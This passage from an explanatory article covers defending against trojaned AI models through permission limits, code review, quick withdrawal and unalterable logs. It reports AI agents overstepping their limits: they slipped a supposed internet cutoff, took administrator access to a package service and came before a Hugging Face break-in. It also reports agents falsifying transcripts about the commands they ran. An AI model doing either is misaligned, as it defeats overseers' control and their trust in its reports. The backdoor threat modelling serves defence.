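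*EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that European agencies are also evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. Secure infrastructure protects their data but doesn't reveal a trojan. Governments may also have run tests that they haven't published. For instance, the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

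### Limiting the damage

A company that can't rule out a trojan can still limit what happens when one activates. OpenAI's agents weren't trojaned, but its experience in July is useful because its controls had to deal with behaviour its staff hadn't expected.

Restricting what an agent may do is the most general protection, since it works even if nobody knows the trigger. The agents that Hu and colleagues trojaned could do little on a machine with no internet access. But an agent usually needs some connections to be useful. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet but reached it through a flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. Many of them shared a credential for that service. Giving each agent its own short-lived credential, limited to what its task requires, would reduce how much a single trojaned agent could reach.

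Restricted permissions don't stop a model from writing insecure code, so someone also has to review its output. Suppose a coding assistant makes n changes a day, a fraction q of them contain the trigger, reviewers catch a fraction c of the resulting flaws, and the company withdraws the model after T days. If the trojan works every time, the expected number of flaws that get through is

n · q · (1 − c) · T.

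If there are 1,000 changes a day, one in 1,000 triggers a flaw, and review catches 90% of flaws, then on average about 27 flaws would get through over nine months, but only one over ten days. Review and quick withdrawal therefore reinforce each other. The low average is less reassuring if the attacker needs only one flaw in the right place.

Quick withdrawal depends on someone acting on the warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced it to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service, and they took the service offline. They resumed cybersecurity tests two days later, and the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in began the next day.

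Withdrawing a model completely can also take longer than expected. OpenAI had shut down all known uses of the main model family involved by 23 July, then found another version still available and shut it down on 29 July. Only a small number of OpenAI's own staff used this model. The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall other people's copies. A company that uses such a model can prepare by keeping a tested replacement, preferably one built on a different base model.

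Code that a model wrote remains in use after the model is withdrawn. If a company has logs showing which code that was, it can re-examine that code instead of everything its programmers produced in the same period. The logs need to be stored where the model can't alter them. METR found that about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command.

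Full records of inputs are especially valuable for investigating trojans, because the input that set off the payload normally contains the trigger, which a buyer could not find by testing. Once she has the trigger, she can search her records for earlier attacks and warn other users of the model. But she has to store everything her customers type, including private data that an intruder could steal.
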